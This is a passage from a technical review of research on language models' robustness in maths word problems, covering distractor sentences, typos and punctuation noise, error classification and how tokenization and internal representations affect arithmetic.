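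| Model | GSM-Symbolic | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The widely quoted 65% drop is the number of percentage points Phi-3-mini lost from its score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set. Even o1-preview, the strongest model on this test, lost 15.3 points.

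### Is the number or the sentence to blame?

A distractor usually adds words as well as a number, and either could cause an error. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences at random positions in GSM8K problems. Sentences with numbers came from other GSM8K problems, and those without came from a list of 20 general facts written with GPT-4's help. Each problem received one, two or three sentences, as many as it already had, or twice as many. In the last case, two-thirds of the sentences were irrelevant.

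The table shows answer accuracy for 7 of the 13 models at the lowest and highest levels.

| Model | Original | One sentence, no number | One sentence, with number | Highest level, no numbers | Highest level, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.41% | 97.04% | 95.74% | 96.74% | 93.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.19% | 96.46% | 95.15% | 95.50% | 94.05% |
| GPT-4o | 96.28% | 96.06% | 94.31% | 95.22% | 92.16% |
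| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.09% | 94.01% | 84.46% | 90.21% | 67.32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.93% | 84.84% | 77.41% | 71.57% | 57.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.98% | 68.84% | 61.63% | 66.34% | 48.29% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 63.53% | 55.42% | 47.46% | 39.58% | 11.98% |

All 13 models did worse when the added sentences contained numbers than when they did not. The difference is clearest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which lost 0.08 points with one general fact added and 9.63 points with one sentence added from another maths problem. The commercial models lost only 3 to 4 points at the highest noise level. They lost more on AIME 2025, a much harder competition set, where o3 fell from 88.67% to 80.67% when the added sentences contained numbers and to 84.67% when they did not.

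The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number, because the two kinds of sentence also differ in other ways. A sentence about James running three sprints sounds more like part of a maths problem than a general fact does. Some sentences in the "with numbers" group, such as "Jennie is helping at her mom's office", contain no number, because Sun and colleagues could take any sentence except the last from the other problem.

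Some failures may also be unrelated to the added sentence. In the published example for o3, Gene has taken four holidays a year since he was 23 and is now 34, and the stored answer is 44 holidays. The model counted both the first and last years and answered 48, without using the inserted sentence about something ringing. It could easily have counted the same way on the original problem.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. It pairs each irrelevant but seemingly relevant clause with a filler clause that has the same length and digits but no bearing on the calculation. Filler with digits lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when models answered directly and by 5.2 points with chain of thought, while filler without digits made no detectable difference. The seemingly relevant clauses lowered accuracy by about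 10 points in both settings. The digits therefore account for roughly half to two-thirds of the loss in this test, and the meaning of the clause accounts for the rest. *MGSM-Pro* can't separate these effects because it introduced irrelevant sentences and new numbers at the same time.

### When the extra information might matter

An added sentence can change a problem's apparent meaning, so ignoring it isn't always right. Sun and colleagues altered a problem in which Rosie runs at 10 miles per hour for 3 hours, and "after that, she runs 5 miles per hour". The question is how far "she" can run in 7 hours, and the answer is 50 miles. They inserted a sentence about Jennie just before "after that", so "she" now seems to mean Jennie. Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated Jennie's distance as 35 miles, and the scoring counted this as an error.

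Another altered problem begins with a tree that will cost $90 to plant, then lists Toula's pastries and ends with the question, "How much was the total cost?" Qwen2.5-Math-7B included the tree, as many people would, and answered $784 instead of $694.

GSM-NoOp has a few debatable cases too. One question asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect what the shopper paid, so the expected answer is $60. But the "if" presents the donation as a condition of the question, and o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. Other cases are clear errors. When a question gave current prices and mentioned that they were 10% lower last year, o1-preview reduced the current prices by 10%.

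Careful construction can avoid most of this ambiguity. Shi and colleagues put every added sentence immediately before the question and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* checked a random sample for whether the answer stayed the same and whether the added clause read naturally and wasn't too easy to dismiss. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built their problems from a graph that links each quantity to the quantities needed to calculate it. They could then attach distractors away from the path to the answer, which guarantees that the calculation doesn't need them. With these distractors, models still made more mistakes, both in choosing a path through the graph and in the arithmetic.

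A model can reject an irrelevant number, such as a shoe size, just because it is out of place. *DAGGER* (2026), a test in Bangla, instead adds numbers about the same kind of object but assigns them to a different person or setting, so a solver has to work out whose objects the question is about. Distractors like these are the hardest to dismiss, but they are also the easiest to write badly, because they work only if the wording leaves no doubt about who owns the objects.

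A model can also ignore information it needs. In another of the altered problems, Carla is 40% of the way through a download when her computer restarts, and she has to begin again. The correct total time is 160 minutes. After an irrelevant sentence about traffic was added, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the traffic, the restart and the failed first attempt as distractions, and answered 100 minutes.

### Stray punctuation

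Random punctuation lowers accuracy even though it adds no facts to the question. In *ArithmAttack*, Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) inserted full stops, commas and four other marks at random positions in maths problems. The number of marks was 10%, 30% or 50% of the number of words. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | GSM8K, clean | 10% | 30% | 50% | MultiArith, clean | MultiArith, 50% |
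|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 82.25% | 81.04% | 78.84% | 77.02% | 99.44% | 83.88% |
| Mathstral | 77.63% | 75.51% | 71.34% | 70.65% | 96.11% | 87.22% |
| Llama 3 | 75.43% | 73.31% | 73.08% | 72.17% | 95.00% | 88.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 73.76% | 73.76% | 70.43% | 67.24% | 93.88% | 88.88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 61.10% | 56.02% | 52.69% | 49.35% | 97.22% | 83.88% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.65% | 45.10% | 36.46% | 35.63% | 89.44% | 72.22% |
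| Mistral | 42.07% | 41.62% | 37.75% | 36.39% | 73.88% | 65.55% |
| Zephyr | 23.27% | 18.04% | 18.04% | 10.08% | 37.22% | 12.77% |

At the highest noise level, accuracy on GSM8K fell by between 3.3 points (Llama 3) and 14.0 points (Gemma 2). Whether noise does more damage on GSM8K or on the easier MultiArith set depends on the measure. Abedin and colleagues conclude that it does more on GSM8K, and most models did get a larger share of their originally solved questions wrong there once noise was added. But in net accuracy, seven of the eight models lost more points on MultiArith at the highest noise level.

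The two measures differ because many answers also changed from wrong to right. Averaged over the three noise levels, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 3.5 points, yet it failed 39.69% of the questions it had originally solved. About 17% of all its answers must therefore have changed from right to wrong, and about 13% from wrong to right. Without a second run on the clean questions, we can't tell how many of these answers would have changed anyway.

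Even punctuation can interfere with a number. A full stop that lands in front of "5" leaves ". 5", which looks like a half.

### Typing errors, padding and a change that helped

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes four basic kinds of typing error: a wrong character, an extra one, a missing one, or two in the wrong order. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a single error can split a familiar word into unusual tokens. "Porblem" looks almost the same as "problem" to a person, but a model may receive it as several fragments it has rarely seen together.

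*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on GSM8K with three groups of prompt changes. Word-level noise includes typing errors, missing small words, extra spaces, and words split or run together. Padding adds quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt. Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.

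| Model | Original | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 65.05% | 50.17% | 20.47% | 53.72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.75% | 50.53% | 49.23% | 65.58% |

Padding lowered Qwen's score by 44.58 points, three times as much as word-level noise did, even though it leaves every word and digit of the problem unchanged. Llama lost only 4.52 points to padding and gained 11.83 from the added context. Averaged over the three groups, Llama did slightly better than on the original questions.

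These starting scores are surprisingly low. In *MGSM-Pro*, Qwen 3 32B solved 89.1% of the original English problems, which also come from GSM8K. The models in *Brittlebench* may therefore have lost many points for reasons other than mathematics, such as giving the answer in an unexpected format. If so, the added context may have helped Llama format its answers, and the padding may have made Qwen format its answers less well. The results show that small changes to a prompt can change a score greatly, but they are weak evidence about how well either model handles numbers.

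As Romanou and colleagues added more typing errors, the accuracy of both models fell fairly steadily across the researchers' whole collection of tests. Typing errors also lowered the average scores of newer commercial models on six multiple-choice sets, from 78.64% to 74.36% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 73.97% to 64.65% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Most of those questions test knowledge or logic rather than calculation.

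### Why a typo in a number is different

Readers can usually repair a misspelt word from its context. If the shop packs 192 pens into 4 "bozes", the word must be "boxes". A mistyped number is much harder to repair. Swapping two digits can turn 192 into 912, and 912 pens also fit equally into 4 boxes, at 228 each, so nothing in the problem reveals the mistake. Another swap gives 129, or 32.25 pens per box. The fraction suggests an error, but readers still can't tell what the original number was.

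If the answer key were still 48, the test would mark a model wrong for correctly dividing 912 by 4. It would also give credit to a model that had memorised the original answer.

A fair test of typing errors has to leave every digit, decimal point, minus sign and percent sign unchanged. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) preserves the digits in GSM8K by changing only letters, but changing letters can also change a quantity. For example, someone who hits Y along with T turns "eight" into "eighty". Words such as "half", "twice" and "each" also need to stay intact, because they determine the calculation.

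Romanou and colleagues kept typing errors out of equations and mathematical expressions. They then used a language model to check whether 2,400 of the altered questions still had the same answers. It flagged only five in which the noise had damaged essential information, through changes such as splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities. The checks covered the six multiple-choice sets but not GSM8K, where the risk is probably higher because most sentences contain a quantity.

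Researchers can also add the noise first and remove the damaged questions afterwards. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), which tested five models on GSM8K and two similar sets, used a language model to judge whether each altered question kept its meaning, then recalculated the results using only the questions that did. Checking matters most when the noise is heavy. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) treats its highest noise level as a stress test rather than as everyday typing, because readers may be unable to recover the information needed for the answer.

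## Do models choose the wrong operation or produce the wrong value?

Models do both. In models that write out their working, planning mistakes are more common than arithmetic mistakes when the replacement numbers are as short as the originals. As the numbers get longer, arithmetic mistakes become more common than planning mistakes in most models. T5, one of the 2022 systems, also misread numbers. The final answer rarely shows which kind of mistake occurred, so researchers examine the equation or the working.

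### The equations that T5 wrote

T5 wrote only an equation, and an ordinary program calculated the result, so T5's mistakes can't be arithmetic errors. Xu and colleagues published one example of a wrong equation from T5 for each of their eight perturbations. In each case, T5 had written the correct equation for the original question.

| Change to the question | Correct equation | T5's equation | What went wrong |
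|---|---|---|---|
| 192 becomes "one hundred and ninety-two" | 192 ÷ 4 = 48 | 92 ÷ 4 = 23 | Part of a number is missing |
| 698 becomes 698.0 | 105 + 698 = 803 | 105 + 688 = 793 | One digit is wrong |
| Tony's $20, $8 and $3 become $20.2, $8.5 and $3.5 | 20.2 − 8.5 − 3.5 = 8.2 | 208.52 − 3.5 = 205.02 | Two numbers are fused and a subtraction is gone |
| Frank's $16 and $8 become $1281 and $478 | 1281 − 478 = 803 | 1215 − 878 = 337 | Both numbers have wrong digits |
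| "Frank had $16" joins a problem about John's shirts | 12 + 4 = 16 | 16 + 12 = 28 | A distractor replaces the 4 |
| "(not 30)" and "(not 119)" follow the 6 and the 8 | 6 × 8 = 48 | 8 × 119 = 952 | A distractor replaces the 6 |
| "How many emails" becomes "how many more emails" | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 + 2 = 10 | The operation is wrong |
| Two sentences about DVDs swap places | 126 − 81 = 45 | 81 − 126 = −45 | The operands are reversed |

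We can sort these errors just by comparing each equation with its question. The numbers 92, 688, 208.52, 1215 and 878 appear nowhere in the text, so T5 must have garbled numbers that do appear there. The 16 and the 119 are in the text, but the solution doesn't need them. When every number is right, as in the last two rows, the error must be in the operation or the order.

A misread number can look like a wrong operation. Tony's problem needs two subtractions, and T5's equation has only one. The 208.52 in that equation contains exactly the digits of 20.2 and 8.5, which suggests that T5 ran the two numbers together and lost the minus sign between them. T5 had subtracted twice when the amounts were whole dollars. Comparing only the operations could suggest instead that T5 forgot one of Tony's purchases.

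The final answer is even less informative about where a model went wrong. T5 got 793 by turning 698 into 688, but a pupil who read both numbers correctly and forgot to carry the 1 from the units column would get the same answer. A system can also get the right answer by the wrong method. John has 16 shirts, so a system that merely copied Frank's $16 would be scored as correct.

Equation accuracy can also count harmless differences as errors. When sentences changed places, T5 got 42 fewer of the 122 equations right (a drop of 34.43 points), but only seven fewer answers. Most of the changed equations were probably additions or multiplications, where order doesn't matter. Reversed subtractions like the DVD one must have been much rarer.

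A more recent paper, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), uses finer categories. It lists six kinds of error in worked solutions: a miscalculation, an invented number, a wrong operator, a valid number in the wrong place, an unnecessary step and a forgotten step. These can overlap. For example, T5's 208.52 is an invented number, and the equation containing it also lacks a step.

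### Arithmetic mistakes with a recognisable pattern

When a model does its own arithmetic, some mistakes leave a pattern in the answer, such as the power-of-ten errors that Atta-Duncan found with converted units. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for two other patterns in plain addition. They gave each model 10,000 sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer.

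In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a digit or more. Bie and colleagues recognise this when the first six digits of the answer match such a shifted sum, which would happen by chance only about 0.002% of the time. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds to 10. They recognise this when the first wrong digit from the left is off by one and is next to a column with one of those totals.

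Carrying errors and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made carrying errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. The test used bare sums, usually far longer than any in a school problem, so these percentages don't apply to word problems.

A pattern in the answer is also weaker evidence when the sum is short. T5 did no carrying at all when it answered 793 for 105 + 698, but the rule above would count this as a close carry error, because the tens column adds up to 10 once the carried 1 is included.

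### Rewriting the working with variables

Chain of thought gives researchers more to examine, but far too much to sort by hand. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) automated this in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*. They turned 250 problems from GSM8K's training set into templates and filled each one 1,000 times with numbers from 1 to 99 and 1,000 times with numbers from 1 to 9,999.

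In one problem, Fabian buys 5 kg of apples at $2 per kilogram and 3 packs of sugar, each $1 cheaper than a kilogram of apples. He pays $13. The template replaces the numbers with *x*, *z*, *y* and *p*, and its answer is the formula *xz* + (*z* − *p*)*y*. The method then works as follows:

1. A model solves a version with numbers, writing out its steps.
2. If the final answer is wrong, another model, Qwen2-math-72b, rewrites the solution with the template's variables. Its instructions are to copy the reasoning even where it is wrong.
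3. A program compares the rewritten formula with the template's formula.
4. If they match, the plan was sound and the mistake is a calculation error. If they differ, it is a reasoning error, even if the solution also contains miscalculations.

Suppose a shop packs 192 pens equally into 4 boxes, and a model has to work out how many pens go into each box. With *x* for the number of pens and *y* for the number of boxes, "192 ÷ 4 = 46" would become *x* ÷ *y*, a calculation error, and "192 × 4 = 768" would become *xy*, a reasoning error. "92 ÷ 4 = 23" is hard to classify because 92 matches neither variable and the scheme has no category for misread numbers.

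The table shows both kinds of error as a percentage of all solutions.

| Model | Original: calculation | Original: reasoning | 1–99: calculation | 1–99: reasoning | 1–9,999: calculation | 1–9,999: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | 2.4 | 9.6 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 49.1 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 2.0 | 7.2 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 48.7 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 1.2 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 39.9 | 8.0 |
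| Mistral-7b | 9.6 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 34.8 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| Deepseek-math-7b | 1.2 | 2.4 | 13.1 | 6.1 | 41.3 | 12.0 |
| Wizardmath-7b | 3.2 | 10.0 | 25.5 | 11.7 | 48.9 | 16.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 44.8 | 19.2 |

Reasoning errors are more common than calculation errors on the original problems. But when the problems use the largest numbers instead, calculation errors rise by 41.5 points on average and reasoning errors by only 9.3.

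Mistral appears to be an exception, with about as many reasoning errors as calculation errors on the largest numbers. Only solutions with a sound plan can count as calculation errors, and Mistral had a sound plan just 60% of the time. It still miscalculated in about 68% of those solutions, the worst rate of the six models, compared with about 43% for Llama-3.1-70b.

The split between reasoning and calculation errors depends on how faithfully Qwen2-math-72b rewrites the solutions. Yang and colleagues checked 50 wrong solutions from each model by hand and found that Qwen2-math-72b had faithfully rewritten 96% of those with calculation errors but only 79% of those with reasoning errors. Some failed rewrites may have repaired a faulty plan, which would turn a reasoning error into a calculation error. In the worst case, where every failed rewrite did this, reasoning errors on numbers up to 99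 would average about 18% and calculation errors about 14%. On numbers up to 9,999, calculation errors would still be more common, at about 40% compared with 24%. The finding that calculation errors are more common is therefore secure for large numbers, but either type could be more common for small ones.

Larger numbers can also change how a model interprets the story. In one template, Samantha washes several loads at a laundromat. Llama-3.1-70b multiplied the price of a washer by the number of loads when the price was $50 and she had 23 loads, but treated the price as a one-time payment when it was $5,274 and she had 8,762 loads. On this template, its reasoning errors rose from 48 to 855 per 1,000 versions.

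Yang and colleagues suspect that the change happened because longer numbers take up more tokens. The price itself may also have caused it, since $5,274 is absurd for one wash but believable for buying a machine. The researchers accepted unrealistic values like this one and report that they didn't affect the reasoning in most of the solutions they sampled. The published laundromat solution also multiplies 8,968 by 8,314 incorrectly, but their method counts the solution only as a reasoning error.

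### Running the model's own plan

Shrestha, Kim and Ross used a similar idea in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but had a computer carry out the model's plan. Their test set, GSM-Ranges, starts from 100 GSM8K problems that involve only one- or two-digit whole numbers and no division. At level 1, each new number has as many digits as the one it replaces. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each further level multiplies both limits by ten, so level 6 uses numbers from 1 million to 10 million. When a problem multiplies two quantities, only one of them grows. Each level has 5,000 problems.

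When a final answer is wrong, GPT-4o translates the model's working into a short Python program that follows the same steps, correcting any miscopied numbers. The program does all the arithmetic. If it produces the right answer, the mistake counts as "non-logical", meaning a slip in arithmetic or copying; otherwise it counts as a logical error. As in the other method, a solution with both kinds of mistake counts as a logical error.

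GPT-4o receives a list of the numbers in the problem but not the problem itself. When given the full text, it tended to repair faulty logic. The variable method may have the same problem, because its rewriting model sees the question. In a hand check of 200 responses, Shrestha and colleagues found that their method had labelled 197 correctly. In a separate check, the method fixed all 50 copying errors.

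Asking a model to label errors directly may be less dependable. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) used o4-mini to label mistakes in solutions to probability problems. A researcher agreed with 25 of 30 labels for copying errors and 23 of 30 for arithmetic errors.

The table gives the GSM-Ranges results for eight models, as percentages of all responses. The figures for o3-mini come from only 100 problems per level.

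| Model | Logical, level 1 | Logical, level 6 | Non-logical, level 1 | Non-logical, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 42.0 |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
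| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the nine models in the main experiment, logical errors rose by 6.6 points from level 1 to level 6 and non-logical errors by 31.5. Hardly any of the non-logical errors were copying mistakes. In samples of 100 responses per model, Shrestha and colleagues found no copying errors at level 4 and seven at level 6, four from Qwen and one each from three other models. These models could evidently copy a seven-digit number almost every time, though the test didn't include number words or unusual formats.

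The logical errors are more surprising, because the correct plan is the same at every level. In one level-6 problem, Finn can see 9,360,266 tadpoles, another 7,180,820 come out of hiding, and 12,947,038 hide under a rock. One model added the last number instead of subtracting it. In another problem, the question gave the age difference between two girls, and a model treated it as the age of one of them.

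A model that makes a logical error may still find the right plan on another attempt. At level 6, Gemma 2 2B used correct logic on 59 of 100 problems with one attempt at each, and on 94 at least once with 48 attempts. The researchers suggest that large numbers are rare in training data.

### Which kind is more common?

When the numbers in a question are changed, the answer depends on whether the arithmetic gets harder. At level 1 of GSM-Ranges, all nine models made more logical errors than non-logical ones. At level 6, non-logical errors were clearly more common in six models, and the two kinds were within 1.3 points of each other in the other three (Gemma 2 2B, Mistral and GPT-4o).

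Results for WizardMath, which both studies tested, show how much the choice of numbers matters. At level 1 of GSM-Ranges, its logical errors outnumbered its non-logical errors by about two to one. With numbers from 1 to 99, its calculation errors outnumbered its reasoning errors by more than two to one. Level 1 keeps the number of digits the same, whereas drawing from 1 to 99 lengthens many of the numbers, because about half the numbers in GSM8K have a single digit, compared with about 9% of the whole numbers from 1 to 99. The studies also used different problems, and only GSM-Ranges excluded division.

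Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic without having to interpret the models' working. They tested separately whether models could write the right expression and whether they could evaluate it. Without chain of thought, the models were better at writing expressions than at evaluating them. Chain of thought raised accuracy at evaluating expressions by 58.7 points on average, and at writing them by 17.6 points with numbers and 6.7 points with letters. Cheng and colleagues argue that arithmetic may therefore explain much of the accuracy models lose on altered problems. Their test can't establish this, because a model that writes the right expression on request may not use it when solving the whole problem.

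Placing a calculation inside a word problem also seems to affect whether models get it right. Shrestha and colleagues took calculations that models had got wrong in word problems and posed them again on their own. Llama 3.2 3B apparently repeated only 3 of its 72 errors from level 1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 10 of 18. They conclude that the surrounding text makes arithmetic harder. But they retested only calculations the models had already got wrong, so some improvement was likely with any new prompt.

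There are fewer error counts for the other perturbations. The models that subtracted the five small kiwis calculated correctly but should not have subtracted them. Yang, Huang and colleagues found that distractors made models choose the wrong reasoning path more often and also make more arithmetic mistakes. When numbers were rewritten, T5's equations show that it misread them, while Mistral's power-of-ten errors with centimetres mostly have the right digits but the wrong scale.

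### Does the written working show where the error arose?

Both sorting methods assume that the written steps led to the final answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this by changing a number or an operator in one step of a model's correct solution, deleting everything after that step, and making the model continue from there. If the model relied on the altered step, its final answer should be wrong.

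On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B usually didn't rely on the altered step. It reached the correct answer without mentioning that step in 94.5% of cases, and it pointed out the mistake and corrected it in 1.6%. The other 3.9% of continuations ended in a wrong answer. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems, 64.5% of continuations ended in a wrong answer.

A visible mistake in the working of an easy problem may therefore have little to do with the final answer. The written steps are a better guide on harder arithmetic, so the labels for large numbers are more credible than those for small ones. These mistakes aren't exactly comparable to a model's own, because the researchers planted them in correct solutions, where the question and the earlier steps still indicated the right value. A model that makes its own mistake may not have that information.

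Models also sometimes correct a mistake without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should have been 13, then used 13 to find the perimeter. Both sorting methods cover only wrong final answers, so they would skip this solution. If the model had then added up the sides incorrectly, the label would depend on which value the translation used. The mistake would count as arithmetic if the translation used 13, but as faulty reasoning if it carried 16 through as a fixed value, because the result would still be wrong.

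## Why do these changes cause errors?

Researchers have proposed four main causes. A model may split a rewritten number into awkward tokens, represent its value poorly, or have seen the format too rarely in training. A small difference in the input may also grow as it passes through the model. Tokenization has the strongest experimental support, but mainly for long numbers. It doesn't easily explain why a model that handles "$5" would fail on "5 dollars", because the 5 is a single token in both.

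### How one number becomes different tokens

GPT-4 and Llama 3 have a token for every string of one to three digits. They split longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. The table applies these rules to 1920, leaving out any tokens for spaces.

| Written as | GPT-4 and Llama 3 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 192 · 0 | 1 · 9 · 2 · 0 |
| 1,920 | 1 · , · 920 | 1 · , · 9 · 2 · 0 |
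| 1920.0 | 192 · 0 · . · 0 | 1 · 9 · 2 · 0 · . · 0 |
| one thousand nine hundred and twenty | At least six tokens | At least six tokens |

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that the older GPT-3 tokenized numbers less consistently, with single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not for others.

When groups of digits start from the left, a token's value depends on how many digits follow it. The token "192" represents 192 in "192", 1,920 in "1920" and 19,200 in "19200". Commas prevent this by making the groups start from the right, so the last group is always ones and the group before it is always thousands.

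### Grouping digits from the left or the right

Singh and Strouse tested whether the grouping matters, using the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After seeing eight worked examples, each model added 90 pairs of numbers with seven to nine digits. GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% of the sums when the numbers had no separators and 97.8% when they had commas. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

GPT-3.5 did about as well when Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with other separators, such as "#", writing 8302080 as 8#302#080. This suggests that commas didn't help simply because they are common in English text and make numbers look familiar. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't help, and neither did separators that grouped the digits from the left, so the extra tokens were not the reason for the improvement.

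GPT-3.5's mistakes also suggest that the way digits are grouped into tokens causes errors. Without separators, it solved only 8.25% of sums whose answer had more digits than either number. In almost every failure, the first three digits of the answer were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the first tokens of the two numbers, 830 and 352, count tens of thousands, but the first token of the answer, 118, counts hundreds of thousands. Extra carries make addition harder for people, but they had no clear effect on GPT-3.5.

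GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the worked examples rewrote the problem with commas before solving it, GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. The effect of grouping was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo.

Singh and Strouse could change the tokens only by changing the text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) kept the text the same but grouped its digits into tokens from the right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. This is the clearest evidence that tokenization itself can cause errors.

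Tokenization still affects the mistakes newer models make. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 adds long numbers more accurately when their length is a multiple of three, so that no group of one or two digits is left over. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misalign two numbers, they most often shift one of them by three digits. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to treat each digit as a separate token, usually shift one by a single digit. But models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so splitting every number into digits doesn't solve the problem.

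These experiments all use bare sums of long numbers, but most numbers in school problems are short enough to be a single token in GPT-4 or Llama 3. Zheng and colleagues also split the full text of GSM8K problems into unusual tokens. The table shows three models' accuracy with normal tokens and the change, in percentage points, with other splits.

| Model | Normal tokens | Random splits | One token per character |
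|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.3% | −6.1 | −8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82.0% | −11.7 | −16.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.9% | −23.1 | −35.8 |

Unusual tokens therefore lower accuracy somewhat on word problems, which is consistent with the penalty Reddy and colleagues estimated for extra tokens per digit. But Qwen kept about 90% of its original accuracy even when every word and number was split into single characters.

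### How models represent digits and sizes

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list at every layer. Researchers study what an activation contains by training a probe, a simple program that uses the activation to predict one fact, such as the tens digit of a number.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first looked at the wrong answers from Llama 3 8B. When the model gets 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. This suggests that the model handles the digits separately.

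The probes support this, recovering every digit of a number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. In both models, the ten values of a digit lie roughly on a circle, like the hours on a clock. This is more surprising for Llama, because it receives numbers up to 999 as single tokens and so must learn which digits they contain.

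Levy and Geva then altered the activations to see whether Llama uses these circles. Moving the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of attempts, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. The circles therefore affect the output, but they may not be the only way the model stores a number.

Levy and Geva applied their probes, trained only on digits, to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. The best result was 68.6%, at layer 14. The model therefore seems to represent number words and digits in only partly the same way, which may be one reason for errors on number words. It may also hold the value of a number word in a form these probes can't read.

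Activations also contain information about a number's overall size. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), size on a logarithmic scale explains 55% to 63% of the variation in how far apart a model places different numbers, while the number of digits explains 8% to 15%. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a helix that combines both kinds of information. The position along the helix gives the size, and the position around it repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found a circular layout for the digits of a sum in the deeper layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model.

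Some strings of digits, such as the emergency number 911, aren't quantities. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six models to judge how similar the two numbers in a pair are, and concluded that models have to balance treating digits as quantities with treating them as text.

A regular pattern in the activations doesn't prove that a model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. They then trained a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and an LSTM, an older design, on the same text. Both developed the patterns, but a probe could identify a number's last digit only in the transformer.

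### Right information, wrong answer

A model can give a wrong answer even when its activations contain the right one. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered 50% to 70% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. Probes trained on the same models' activations identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time.

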